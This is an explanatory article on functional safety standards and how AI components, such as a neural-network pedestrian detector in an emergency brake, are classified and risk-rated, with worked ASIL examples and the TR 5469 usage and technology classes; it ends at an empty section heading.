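# Classifying AI requirements and risk in a functional safety lifecycle

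## What is settled about safety before a system is designed?

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with protective functions, the parts of a machine, plant or vehicle that must act correctly when something goes wrong. In a passenger lift, it covers the electrical circuit that stops the lift when the doors open, but not the thick cables that also help make the lift safe. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the field's main international standard, IEC 61508, in 1998 and last revised it in 2010, according to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The standard applies to electrical, electronic and programmable systems of any kind. Industries have based their own standards on it, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

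Before any design work, engineers who follow these standards decide which protective functions the equipment needs and how reliable each one must be. They do this first because a function can work as specified and still do the wrong thing. Accidents of this kind are familiar, and testing against the faulty specification will not reveal the mistake. Britain's Health and Safety Executive published a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, and IEC (2022) repeats the breakdown in its overview of the standard. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of the incidents, against 15% for design and implementation. The sample is small (44% is fifteen incidents) and comes from an older generation of plant and machinery.

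An invented car, used here as an example, has an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians. A camera behind the windscreen films the road ahead, and a detector marks each pedestrian in the picture. The detector is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on example images. Ordinary hand-written software then works out whether the car is about to hit the person and, if so, applies the brakes. The detector can make two hazardous errors. It can miss a pedestrian, so the car drives on. Or it can mark a pedestrian where there is only a shadow or a poster, so the car brakes hard for no reason, perhaps with a lorry ten metres behind.

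### Hazards, harm and two meanings of risk

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, takes its safety vocabulary from IEC 61508. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is the identical Indian edition. The report defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. Lundteigen illustrates the difference with a washing machine. The rotating drum and the water are hazards while the machine runs, but the hazardous event occurs only when someone opens the door. In the car, the hazard is the vehicle's moving mass of a tonne and a half. "The car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path" and "the car brakes hard on a clear road" are both hazardous events.

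In functional safety, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. TR 5469 also lists the organisational meaning from the management standard ISO 31000, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This effect can be good or bad, and the objectives can be of any kind. A carmaker's risk register might include late delivery of the detector or the chance that it sells better than planned, neither of which injures anyone. The term "high risk" may refer to largely unrelated quantities in a company's AI policy and its hazard analysis. From its overview of functional safety onwards, TR 5469 uses "risk" only in the sense that concerns harm.

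Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so somebody has to decide what is tolerable. The sources differ slightly on the basis for that decision. TR 5469 ties it to the current state of the art, while IEC's overview ties it to the current values of society. Neither basis gives a number by itself. Authorities, companies or whole industries set the acceptance criteria, and engineers work from those.

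A safety function, such as the emergency brake, brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there in respect of a specific hazardous event. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such functions working correctly, and it is only one way of dealing with a hazard. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the accepted order of preference: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Safety functions belong to the second step. The basic guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004) also states that inherent safety through design is of primary importance. For example, a town can protect pedestrians without any electronics by closing a street to cars.

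### From concept to realisation

IEC 61508 divides the safety lifecycle into sixteen phases, from the first idea to decommissioning. Five come before anyone specifies or designs the electronic safety system.

The concept phase is for understanding the equipment and its surroundings. The standard calls this the "equipment under control", meaning the machine, plant or vehicle where the hazards lie. The second phase, scope definition, sets a boundary around it. Lundteigen warns against drawing the boundary too tightly, because someone who analyses a ship's propeller alone will miss how it interacts with the engine. She also keeps safety systems outside the boundary, since engineers add these only after they know what the unprotected equipment can do.

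That rule doesn't fully fit the emergency brake. A car without the protective function can already hit a pedestrian, but the function introduces the danger of braking automatically when nothing is in the way. The analysts therefore have to examine the function as well as the car. ISO 26262 starts its analysis from the vehicle function, so the analysis includes both missed and needless braking from the beginning.

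Hazard and risk analysis is the third phase. Lundteigen builds it on three questions that Kaplan and Garrick posed in 1981: what could go wrong, how often does it happen, and what are the consequences? For each hazardous event *i* she writes

Risk*ᵢ* = F*ᵢ* × C*ᵢ*

where F*ᵢ* is how often the event occurs and C*ᵢ* is the range of its possible consequences, since one event can end in a bruise or a death. Experts in the design and operation of the equipment usually do this together in a workshop, working through checklists or a structured method. They cover intended use and also misuse that one can reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car brakes by itself. Then they compare each risk with the acceptance criteria.

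Engineers can list the hazardous events before deciding whether a camera, a radar or a neural network will detect pedestrians. The list therefore describes what the car does on the road, not how its parts fail. This is the main reason the early phases carry over to AI as well as they do, since a collision with a pedestrian is equally bad whatever technology missed the person.

The fourth phase sets an overall safety requirement for each intolerable risk, still without specifying a technology. The fifth phase, allocation, divides these requirements between electronic safety systems and other measures. For the car, a softer bonnet can make some collisions less severe and a speed limiter can make them rarer. The automatic brake must provide the rest of the required risk reduction. In a simple IEC example, an event that kills one person would happen about once in 10 years without protection.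 A safety function with a risk reduction of 80 reduces its frequency to about once in 800 years without changing its severity.

Three planning phases, for operation, validation and installation, run in parallel. In the ninth phase, engineers write the detailed safety specification for the electronic system, and in the tenth, realisation, they design and build it. Collecting images and training the detector fit naturally into realisation. By then, in principle, other people have written down what the detector must achieve.

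### The two halves of a safety requirement

A safety requirement specifies what the function must do and how reliably it must do it. IEC calls these the functionality, which comes from the hazard analysis, and the safety integrity, which comes from the risk assessment. In its example of a pressure vessel, the functionality is that a valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, to prevent a rupture. The integrity requirement is safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), with a risk reduction of 150.

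For the brake, the functionality might be to begin braking early enough to stop short when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver has not reacted. This is worded much like the valve's functionality, but "pedestrian" has no measurable threshold comparable to 2.6 bar. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a child on a scooter, a worker half out of a manhole or a person lying in the road counts as one.

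The standard grades the other half with a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. For functions that act continuously, or at least once a year on average, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. For functions that are needed less often, it is the probability of failing when called upon. Lundteigen gives the hourly bands below. The last column is calculated from them, assuming a year of uninterrupted running (8,760 hours).

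| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years between failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 |

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train maker Alstom, translates SIL 4 as one failure every 100,000 years. That is right only for the strict end of the SIL 4 band. At the lenient end, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour means one failure in 10⁸ hours on average, or about 11,400 years.

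At 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, a single machine would average one such failure in about 11,400 years of continuous operation. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year accumulate 4 × 10⁸ hours, so at the same rate the fleet would have about four dangerous failures a year. The draft third edition of the standard's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sets 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest target for a single safety system, on the view that this is about what relatively complex systems can achieve at present.

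A SIL applies to a whole safety function, which here includes everything from the lens to the brake pads. Engineers can apply the standard to the detector, but the detector cannot have a final SIL of its own, so the phrase "a SIL 2 neural network" is imprecise. Road vehicles use a related scale, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, which engineers assign by rating each hazardous event.

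### Broken parts, built-in mistakes and functions that fall short

Some failures occur at random, though the hourly bands suggest that all do. For example, the camera's image sensor can degrade after years of heat and vibration, or a connector can corrode. IEC calls these random hardware failures, and they were designers' main concern in the 1970s. Engineers can estimate their rates from test and field data, add a second channel where one is too unreliable, and calculate the resulting failure rate.

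Systematic failures have a fixed cause in the design, the specification, the manufacturing process or the way people operate and maintain the equipment, and only changing that cause removes them. If a programmer confuses metres with feet in the software that computes the distance to the pedestrian, every car with that software misjudges every distance in the same way. A second computer running the same program gives no protection against the error. IEC's list of causes also includes forgotten safety functions, human error and electromagnetic interference. According to IEC's overview, SILs exist because of systematic failures.

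Strictly, a rate per hour cannot apply to a mistake in a program. IEC's draft states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows engineers to treat the numerical target as achieved once they have met all the standard's requirements. For software, then, a SIL works mostly as a level of effort, with higher levels bringing stricter demands on architecture, programming methods, tools and procedures. Lundteigen reproduces some of the recommendations, such as using a strongly typed programming language, which lets the compiler catch many errors before the program runs. Engineers rely on experience and judgement to infer from "we followed the methods for SIL 3" that "dangerous failures are rarer than one in ten million hours". They have long experience with conventional software but much less with learned components.

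The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 deals with a further case, in which nothing is broken and the software runs as built, but the function is not good enough for the situation. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", and the Bureau of Indian Standards text mentions performance limitations as one of the aspects it covers. Such a shortfall in specification or performance is called a functional insufficiency, and a circumstance that turns it into dangerous behaviour is called a triggering condition. Suppose the detector is bad at recognising people whose outline is partly hidden. This does no damage until a man crosses at dusk behind a large open umbrella. The umbrella and the dusk are the triggering condition, and a technician who inspected the car afterwards would find no fault.

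The line between an insufficiency and a systematic failure is not always clear. The detector's failure to see the man also has a fixed cause that only a change to the detector will remove, which sounds much like the definition of a systematic failure. Whether the detector failed to meet its requirements, or met them and still fell short, depends on exactly what they were. Engineers can usually tell when the requirement is a precise threshold, but when it is "detect pedestrians", two competent engineers may classify the same accident differently. The distinction is useful in practice because a search for broken parts and coding errors will not find the problem with the umbrella, so somebody has to look for it separately.

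### How a learned component comes about

For ordinary software, engineers write a specification, programmers turn it into code, and reviewers check the code against the specification. Nobody makes a pedestrian detector this way, because nobody can write rules that describe what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

Developers instead collect images, often a very large number of them, and people draw a box around every pedestrian in each one. The neural network is a long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. If these start out random, so does its output. A training program runs an image through the network, compares the resulting boxes with the human ones and computes a number for the size of the error, the loss. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. In symbols, training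 searches for weights θ that make the average loss

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible. Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ the human boxes for it, f_θ the network, ℓ the loss on one image and n the number of images. When the loss stops falling usefully, the developers fix the weights and count the errors on other images that played no part in training.

The formula does not define a pedestrian. The network's output about pedestrians depends on the images and boxes, and on the developers' choice of network and loss. If the people drawing the boxes ignored anyone behind a bus-shelter window, the trained network will tend to miss them too, and the formula will count this as correct. Training data therefore takes the place of much of the specification. Lundteigen describes an AI system's specification as implicit in its training data and vaguer than a conventional one. *The Application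 of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, the British engineering institution, adds that an algorithm inherits the imperfections of its data and the assumptions behind the statistics.

Because the formula takes an average, if only one image in 10,000 shows a person in a wheelchair, a network that misses every one of them is barely penalised. TR 5469 warns more generally that training can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. A hazard analysis weights an event by the harm it can do as well as its frequency, but a training set assembled from ordinary driving does not include any weighting for harm unless someone adds it.

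The car must still meet the written safety requirement to brake for people in its path. In conventional software, engineers break that requirement down into smaller written requirements, down to individual lines of code. In the detector, the breakdown stops at the neural network and does not reach its individual weights. A reviewer can therefore learn why line 212 of the braking program compares two distances, but cannot get a useful explanation for the value of one weight among millions.

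Safety logic ran on electromechanical relays until the 1980s, and when programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted that they were suitable. Lundteigen lists their complaints that software was less transparent, harder to verify and too easy to modify, and that its faults could stay hidden until rare conditions exposed them. The profession responded with strict rules for specifying, writing and checking programs, and safety software is now routine. Learned components draw similar complaints, but this precedent gives less reason to hope for the same outcome than the similarity suggests, because most of those rules presuppose an explicit specification to check the program against.

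Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI, because it is hard to show that an AI system has properties the standard requires of software, such as a correct specification and predictable behaviour. IEC's draft of the third edition allows AI technology that existing methods can assure, and also technology that needs extra methods, provided developers follow a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft excludes AI for which no adequate methods exist, but it lets engineers apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs it. The chip that runs the detector can therefore have a reliability target in failures per hour even if the network cannot. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the finished edition.

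## How is the risk of an AI function rated before its design exists?

Carmakers carry out the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) that ISO 26262 prescribes. This produces a list of hazardous events, each rated with an ASIL or with QM ("quality management"), which means that the event needs no ASIL. Companies normally keep these lists confidential, but Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) published one, with reasons for the ratings, in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. It covers a driverless vehicle that drives slowly along the hard shoulder of German motorways behind a maintenance crew to shield the crew from traffic. The researchers worked with MAN, Bosch and other manufacturers.

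### From a function to a hazardous event

The analysts first describe what the vehicle function does and where its boundary lies. They then list the functions it includes and ask how each could go wrong, usually using prompt words such as "none", "too much" and "too late". For the protective vehicle's brakes, one possible failure was braking when nobody wants it.

The harm from a malfunction depends on where it happens, so the analysts combine each malfunction with driving situations to find the hazardous events, rather than rating the malfunction alone. Stolte and colleagues regard unwanted full braking as no hazard when the protective vehicle is in its safe-halt mode on the hard shoulder, because the vehicle is barely moving. When a human is driving the vehicle to the roadworks, with traffic behind it moving at up to 90 km/h, the same malfunction can cause a serious rear-end collision.

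Each of the emergency brake's two errors needs a rating in several situations. Needless braking may damage a bumper in a queue at 5 km/h, but it could kill someone on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

Stolte and colleagues repeated this process several times because they kept finding functions they had missed or described inconsistently. They warn that relying on expert knowledge alone can leave out scenarios, and events missing from the list don't get rated.

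### Severity, exposure and controllability

Each hazardous event gets three ratings: severity, exposure and controllability. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020), a study for the US Federal Transit Administration, defines severity as the potential harm. Exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in the situation where the hazard matters, and controllability is how easily the driver or somebody else can avert the harm.

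Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light and moderate injuries) and S2 (severe injuries that the victim will probably survive) to S3 (injuries where survival is uncertain). Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). According to Becker and colleagues, 90 to 99% of drivers can avert a C2 event, and fewer than 90% can avert a C3 event.

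*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts the three classes into an ASIL.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
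| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for finding the ASIL by adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower total is QM, as is any event with a zero among its classes. A one-step change in any of the three ratings therefore changes the result by one level, at least for totals of 6 and above.

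Exposure describes how often the vehicle is in the situation, not how often the function fails. The failure rate cannot be an input, because no design exists yet that could fail, and the ASIL is the requirement that will later limit that rate. Exposure can still be hard to determine. Becker and colleagues point out that crossing a railway line is rare for vehicles in general but routine for a bus whose route includes a level crossing, and they found no guidance in ISO 26262 on which frequency to use.

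Engineers write a safety goal for every event that receives an ASIL, as *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes. They write none for QM events. If several events lead to the same goal, the goal takes the highest ASIL among them.

### Rating the two errors of the emergency brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) analyses a system very close to the running example. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator and uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. After a HARA workshop, the team described the hazards without assigning ASILs. They described a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, since the driver can brake. They described needless braking, which they call "ghost braking", as severe and possibly fatal, with very low controllability because the driver has no chance to counteract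 it.

The ratings below are illustrative, and another team could defend different ones.

| Hazardous event | Classes with a driver | ASIL | Classes without a driver | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fails to brake for a pedestrian crossing a town street at 50 km/h | S3, E3, C2 | B | S3, E3, C3 | C |
| Car brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind | S2, E4, C3 | C | S2, E4, C3 | C |

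The classes for needless braking follow a row in Stolte and colleagues' list. Their justification includes a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, keeps 35 metres away and brakes at 6 m/s². At 90 km/h, that driver needs about 90 metres to stop, so he stops in time if the vehicle in front slows at 4 m/s² but hits it if it slows at more than about 5.7 m/s². This fits the team's ratings of C2 for an unexpected slowing at 4 m/s² and C3 for unexpected full braking. Few of their ratings can be checked this way. They say they rated severity and controllability purely by expert judgement and investigated only some aspects of exposure.

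The C2 rating for the missed pedestrian is harder to justify. An emergency brake acts when the driver has not reacted, so the drivers who need it are mostly those who would fail to control the event. Rating the event C2 means averaging over all drivers in that street, most of whom would have braked anyway. The justification is that a missed detection leaves the pedestrian no worse off than if the car had no emergency brake, but this argument weakens once drivers start to rely on the brake.

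With these classes, needless braking receives a stricter ASIL than hitting a pedestrian, because the driver may still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but cannot counter needless braking. This makes it difficult to set the threshold for a learned detector, which typically gives each detection a confidence score and reports a pedestrian only when the score is high enough. Raising the threshold reduces needless braking but increases misses, and the HARA sets a separate requirement for each error without specifying how to trade one against the other.

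### When nobody is expected to intervene

The engineering society SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. From Level 3, the driver no longer has to supervise all the time, and at Levels 4 and 5 the system does not rely on a human at all. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, controllability can be expected to rise to C3 in general from Level 3 upwards, since the person on board may be unable to drive. In the illustrative table, this raises the missed pedestrian's rating from B to C, even if the detector is exactly the same. With E4 instead of E3, the rating would rise from C to D.

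Becker and colleagues saw the same effect in city buses. Buses encounter more pedestrians than cars do, which raised severity and exposure, but a trained professional driver improved controllability, so the ASILs were similar to those for cars. They caution that this offset may not hold at Levels 4 and 5, where there may be no trained driver.

A driverless function can still get a low rating, because other people can also avert harm. The protective vehicle drives unmanned at no more than 12 km/h, and Stolte and colleagues rated its detection of obstacles, including people, QM because anyone in the way can generally step aside. Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, rated driverless delivery vans that a central computer guides around a depot. If people are kept out, they rated the goal that the depot's sensors must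 detect obstacles QM below 10 mph and ASIL A at 10 to 25 mph. If people are free to walk about, they rated it ASIL C at 10 to 25 mph. A company that cannot meet ASIL C can therefore start by running the vans slowly and keeping people out, which is roughly what they recommend.

However, one of their explanations is circular. They rate the loss of a van's own obstacle detection only B at the higher speed with people nearby, because the on-board emergency brake provides some controllability. But in their design, that brake acts on a signal from the obstacle detection, so it would not work in the event they are rating. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, 2018), a study for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, avoided this by leaving safeguards such as redundant sensors out of the hazard analysis and considering them only afterwards.

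*Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) takes the opposite approach and redefines controllability as the vehicle's own ability to avoid the hazard, or reduce its consequences, through a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as pulling over. This definition works without a driver, but it makes the rating depend on a protective function that has not been designed yet and may rely on the same learned detector.

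Stolte and colleagues counted one safeguard, and they accounted for it properly. They first rated crossing the line into the motorway lane ASIL D, which would have applied to the sensors, the control logic and the steering. They then added a limit on the steering angle, so that the vehicle could only drift slowly into the lane and other drivers would have time to react. The goal of staying behind the line dropped to ASIL B, and ASIL D now applied to the steering limit, which is far easier to check than the perception of lane markings.

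### The controller as a black box

None of these ratings depended on whether the perception was learned or hand-written. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) makes this argument for control systems in general. The paper discusses SILs, but the same reasoning applies to ASILs. A control system receives information from sensors and acts on equipment through actuators. To set its SIL, analysts ask what happens to people if it behaves wrongly. To answer that, they need to know the equipment and its surroundings, but not what is inside the control system. The ordinary methods therefore determine the SIL whether the system contains a neural network or a relay. Only the rules for assessing whether the system achieves that SIL may have to change.

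The paper considers several applications on this basis. Nursing robots that carry patients or give medicine would surely need a SIL, as would autonomous driving. Whether speech recognition needs one depends on how the result is used. Assistance systems would normally need no SIL "if a human can always override the system". The emergency brake is an assistance system, but it doesn't meet this condition when it brakes needlessly, because the lorry arrives before the driver can override it.

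The argument is right about severity, which depends on the collision and not on the detector, but it is weaker elsewhere. In its guidance, the IET notes that failure modes depend on the AI technology and suggests inviting a data scientist to the hazard analysis. At the vehicle level, most of these failures amount to braking too little, too much or at the wrong time, which a competent team would list anyway. However, a team used to sensors that either work or fail might not think of a detector that finds and loses the same pedestrian several times a second, which could make the car brake, release and brake again. This calls for a better list of failures, but the rating method can stay as it is.

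A low exposure class can understate the risk of a learned component because it assumes that failures coincide with the situation only by chance. Suppose that dusk with rain makes up 1% of driving time. If a camera fails at random, only about 1% of its failures will happen in dusk and rain, so it is reasonable to set a less strict requirement for the camera. But if dusk and rain cause a detector to fail, all its failures happen in that 1% of driving time, and an average failure rate that looked good enough for a rare situation is a hundred times too optimistic. The less strict requirement would still be reasonable if engineers stated it per hour of dusk and rain, but they would have to know in advance that these conditions trigger the failures.

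The argument also applies only to the element under analysis, not to the elements around it. The IET notes that an AI system may make a safety function act more often. In IEC's example, a risk reduction of 80 was enough for an event that would otherwise happen once in 10 years. If a learned controller caused the same event every year, the safety function would need a risk reduction of 800 to achieve the same result. Analysts cannot rate the safety function without some estimate of how often the learned controller errs.

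None of this requires a separate rating method for AI, and Braband and Schäbe's conclusion broadly holds. But an ASIL C rating for a missed pedestrian describes how much depends on the detector, and it is not evidence that any neural network can be that dependable. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a 2024 survey by Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, concluded that the assurance methods then in use could not address the challenges inherent in AI systems. Braband and Schäbe leave open whether AI can be dependable enough. They sketch how an AI component might use part of a system's failure budget, and they see only two ways to avoid an extensive assessment: use AI where it is not safety-relevant, or let a conventional system take full responsibility for safety.

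A team whose technology cannot meet a rating can still change the function, but lowering the rating for that reason would defeat its purpose. Stolte and colleagues first wanted their vehicle to drive around obstacles by using the motorway's right lane. They dropped this as too difficult for the project and confined unmanned driving to the hard shoulder and the slip lanes.

### A QM function that can still cause a crash

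An ISO 26262 analysis covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. The NHTSA lane-centring study therefore excluded perception failures and poor lighting unless the electronics malfunctioned, and said the excluded cases needed a separate analysis. Perception failures in working electronics are functional insufficiencies, which ISO 21448 covers. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that companies wrongly skip the ISO 21448 analysis for components rated QM.

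The case studied is a hands-off driving feature that steers the car on certain roads, such as motorways with clear lane markings, while the driver supervises. These roads belong to its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. The feature becomes available only when perception software, much of it learned, classifies the car as inside the ODD. In the scenario, the car is on an ordinary road that runs close to a motorway and resembles one. The software wrongly locates the car on the motorway, the feature offers to take over, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

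They analysed unintended activation on roads close to a motorway in both the HARA and the ISO 21448 analysis. In the HARA, the event was a sideways collision, which they rated S2, E2 and C2, giving QM. They added that the goal was not safety-relevant, because a Level 2 driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe, and they specified no safe state. In the ISO 21448 analysis, which has no exposure class, they again rated the scenario S2 and C2. Under that analysis, developers must evaluate the residual risk against an acceptance criterion if both severity and controllability are above zero, so the event needed further work even though it had needed no safety goal in the HARA.

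To find out how the error might arise, they drew a cause tree, a diagram that starts from the collision and branches back through its possible causes. One branch led to a latent learning problem, an unnoticed flaw that the perception model acquired in training. They then assumed that the residual risk was too high and, to reduce it, required the system to use several kinds of sensing to make sure that the car is within its ODD.

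The paper's analysis table uses "and" in the ISO 21448 rule, but its text and conclusion use "or". Only "and" makes sense, since with "or" an event that injures nobody would need evaluation merely because nobody could control it. The paper also attributes the gap between the standards to events with severity and controllability of at most 1, which are always QM. That explanation doesn't cover its own case, which is rated S2 and C2. According to its table, such a case is QM at E1 and E2, ASIL A at E3 and ASIL B at E4.

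The QM result thus depends on the exposure class, and the paper gives no reason for choosing E2. Someone who commutes every day on a road beside a motorway is in the situation every day. The location itself may also mislead the software, in which case the rating should not be lowered because the situation is rare. The controllability class is also doubtful, because the paper says that drivers may not know the conditions for safe activation. If that justified C3 instead of C2, the event would be ASIL A even at E2. An ordinary HARA with slightly more cautious ratings would therefore have assigned the event an ASIL.

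### What counts as acceptable

For the evaluation that ISO 21448 requires, a company needs an acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues name four principles from which it can derive one:

- **ALARP**, "as low as reasonably practicable": reduce the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
- **GAMAB**, from the French for "globally at least as good": the new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.
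- **MEM**, minimal endogenous mortality: the system may add only slightly to the natural death rate of the age group that is least likely to die.
- **Positive risk balance**: the harm that the system prevents must outweigh the new harm it causes.

They summarise all four as a guarantee that the function is no riskier than a competent human driver or the existing system, and that its benefits outweigh any new risks. This fits GAMAB and positive risk balance but not the other two. Suppose the emergency brake prevents 100 serious injuries a year and causes five by braking needlessly. The balance is clearly positive, but ALARP would still require a cheap software change that would prevent four of the five. Comparing totals also ignores who gets hurt, since the five are mostly people in cars and the 100 are pedestrians.

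A principle becomes usable once somebody turns it into a number. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, this target allows one event in 10,000 hours, which is ten times the highest rate of dangerous failures that SIL 1 allows, though an undesired event need not be dangerous. They do not compare the hands-off feature with this or any other target, but assume "for the purposes of this discussion" that the preliminary estimate exceeds the criterion. Their case therefore contains no evidence that the feature is unacceptably risky, or that more diverse sensing would make it acceptable.

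The paper's main claim still holds, and it barely depends on the hands-off example. Of the 36 combinations in the ASIL table, 18 are QM, and all 18 have severity and controllability above zero. An event in any of those cells needs no safety goal under ISO 26262 but needs an evaluation under ISO 21448. The example shows a plausible way this could matter, since no part was broken and the driver did what the car's design encouraged. A company that uses the ASIL to decide which learned components need a safety analysis would not have analyzed the one that put the car on the wrong road.

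## How is AI inside a safety system classified by its use and its technology?

Engineers cannot tell from an ASIL or a SIL whether they can build a function from a neural network. ISO/IEC TR 5469 partly addresses this by classifying AI along two axes. The usage level, from A1 to D, describes AI's role in relation to a safety function. The technology class, from I to III, describes how far known methods can assure the technology. Engineers look up the pair in a table to see whether existing functional safety standards are enough, whether they need further methods, or whether adequate methods do not exist yet.

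Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, report that the AI standards committee developed the document in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508. This helps explain why the document's classes have since appeared in drafts of that standard.

### The part that AI plays

The middle column below paraphrases the definitions in the Bureau of Indian Standards text. The examples are invented.

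| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example around the emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system, which can decide automatically with its help | The detector marks a pedestrian and the car brakes |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system, but cannot lead to an automatic decision | A network notices a dirty camera lens and lights a warning lamp |
| B1 | Only helps to develop the system, whose function can decide automatically | A code generator writes part of the braking program |
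| B2 | Only helps to develop the system, whose function cannot decide automatically | A code generator writes the program for the warning lamp |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned cruise control picks the speed, and so affects how often the brake must act |
| D | Stays outside the safety function and has no effect on it, because engineers have separated the two | A speech assistant runs on the same computer behind a software partition |

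The B levels are for tools that stay in the developers' office. A detector that developers train before the car goes on sale does all its learning during development, but it is not at level B because it goes into the car. The function that developers build with a tool determines whether the tool is B1 or B2, regardless of what the tool itself does. A program that writes safety code and one that only tidies its layout would therefore both be B1 if the code applies the brakes.

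Level A2 also needs some care, because TR 5469 gives diagnostics as its example but adds that the evaluation can change with the importance of the diagnostic. The warning lamp for a dirty lens is a minor aid if the car has three other ways to detect a blind camera, but it is far more important if it is the only way.

The technical report's example for level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, meaning how often the system has to act. Level C also includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. For level D, the report mentions a sandbox or a hypervisor, either of which can keep one program from interfering with another on the same computer.

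### How far known methods reach

AI belongs to class I if engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards. Simple linear functions and logical rules with hand-set parameters usually qualify. Some machine learning also qualifies if engineers can analyse and verify the parameters after training. For example, a program might fit a braking-distance formula with three coefficients to test-track measurements. An engineer can compare the coefficients with the physics of tyres and then treat the formula like any other.

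In class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. TR 5469 places a camera network for driving in this class. Class III is for technology that existing standards cannot handle and for which nobody can identify suitable additional methods. TR 5469 gives no worked example of class III, though it notes that deep-learning models are more likely to belong to class II or III. A plausible candidate is a controller that keeps adjusting its weights in traffic, since every test result would describe an earlier version.

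The class therefore does not depend on how well the AI performs. A crude rule that is often wrong could be in class I, and a very accurate network could be in class III if nobody knows how to show that it is accurate enough.

In condensed form, the table that combines the two axes looks like this:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing risk-reduction concepts can apply | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
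| D | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply |

The last row allows even class III technology because, by the definition of level D, the safety function does not depend on the AI if the separation works. The engineers then have to prove that the separation works instead.

Footnotes to the table restrict every level except D to offline learning, which means that the AI learns only during development. At level D, it may continue learning in operation. Elsewhere, the technical report calls for very careful consideration before using self-adapting systems at levels A to C but does not rule them out.

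Five of the six levels share one row here because the original table words them identically. The introduction to TR 5469 says the report gives an overview of the relative risk of different combinations, but the table does not rank levels A1 to C. A note says that each level has its own appropriate set of requirements for class II and refers readers to the chapters on properties, testing, architecture and processes. A team that moves its AI from A1 to A2 therefore can't tell from the table which requirements it may drop.

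### Several classes in one network

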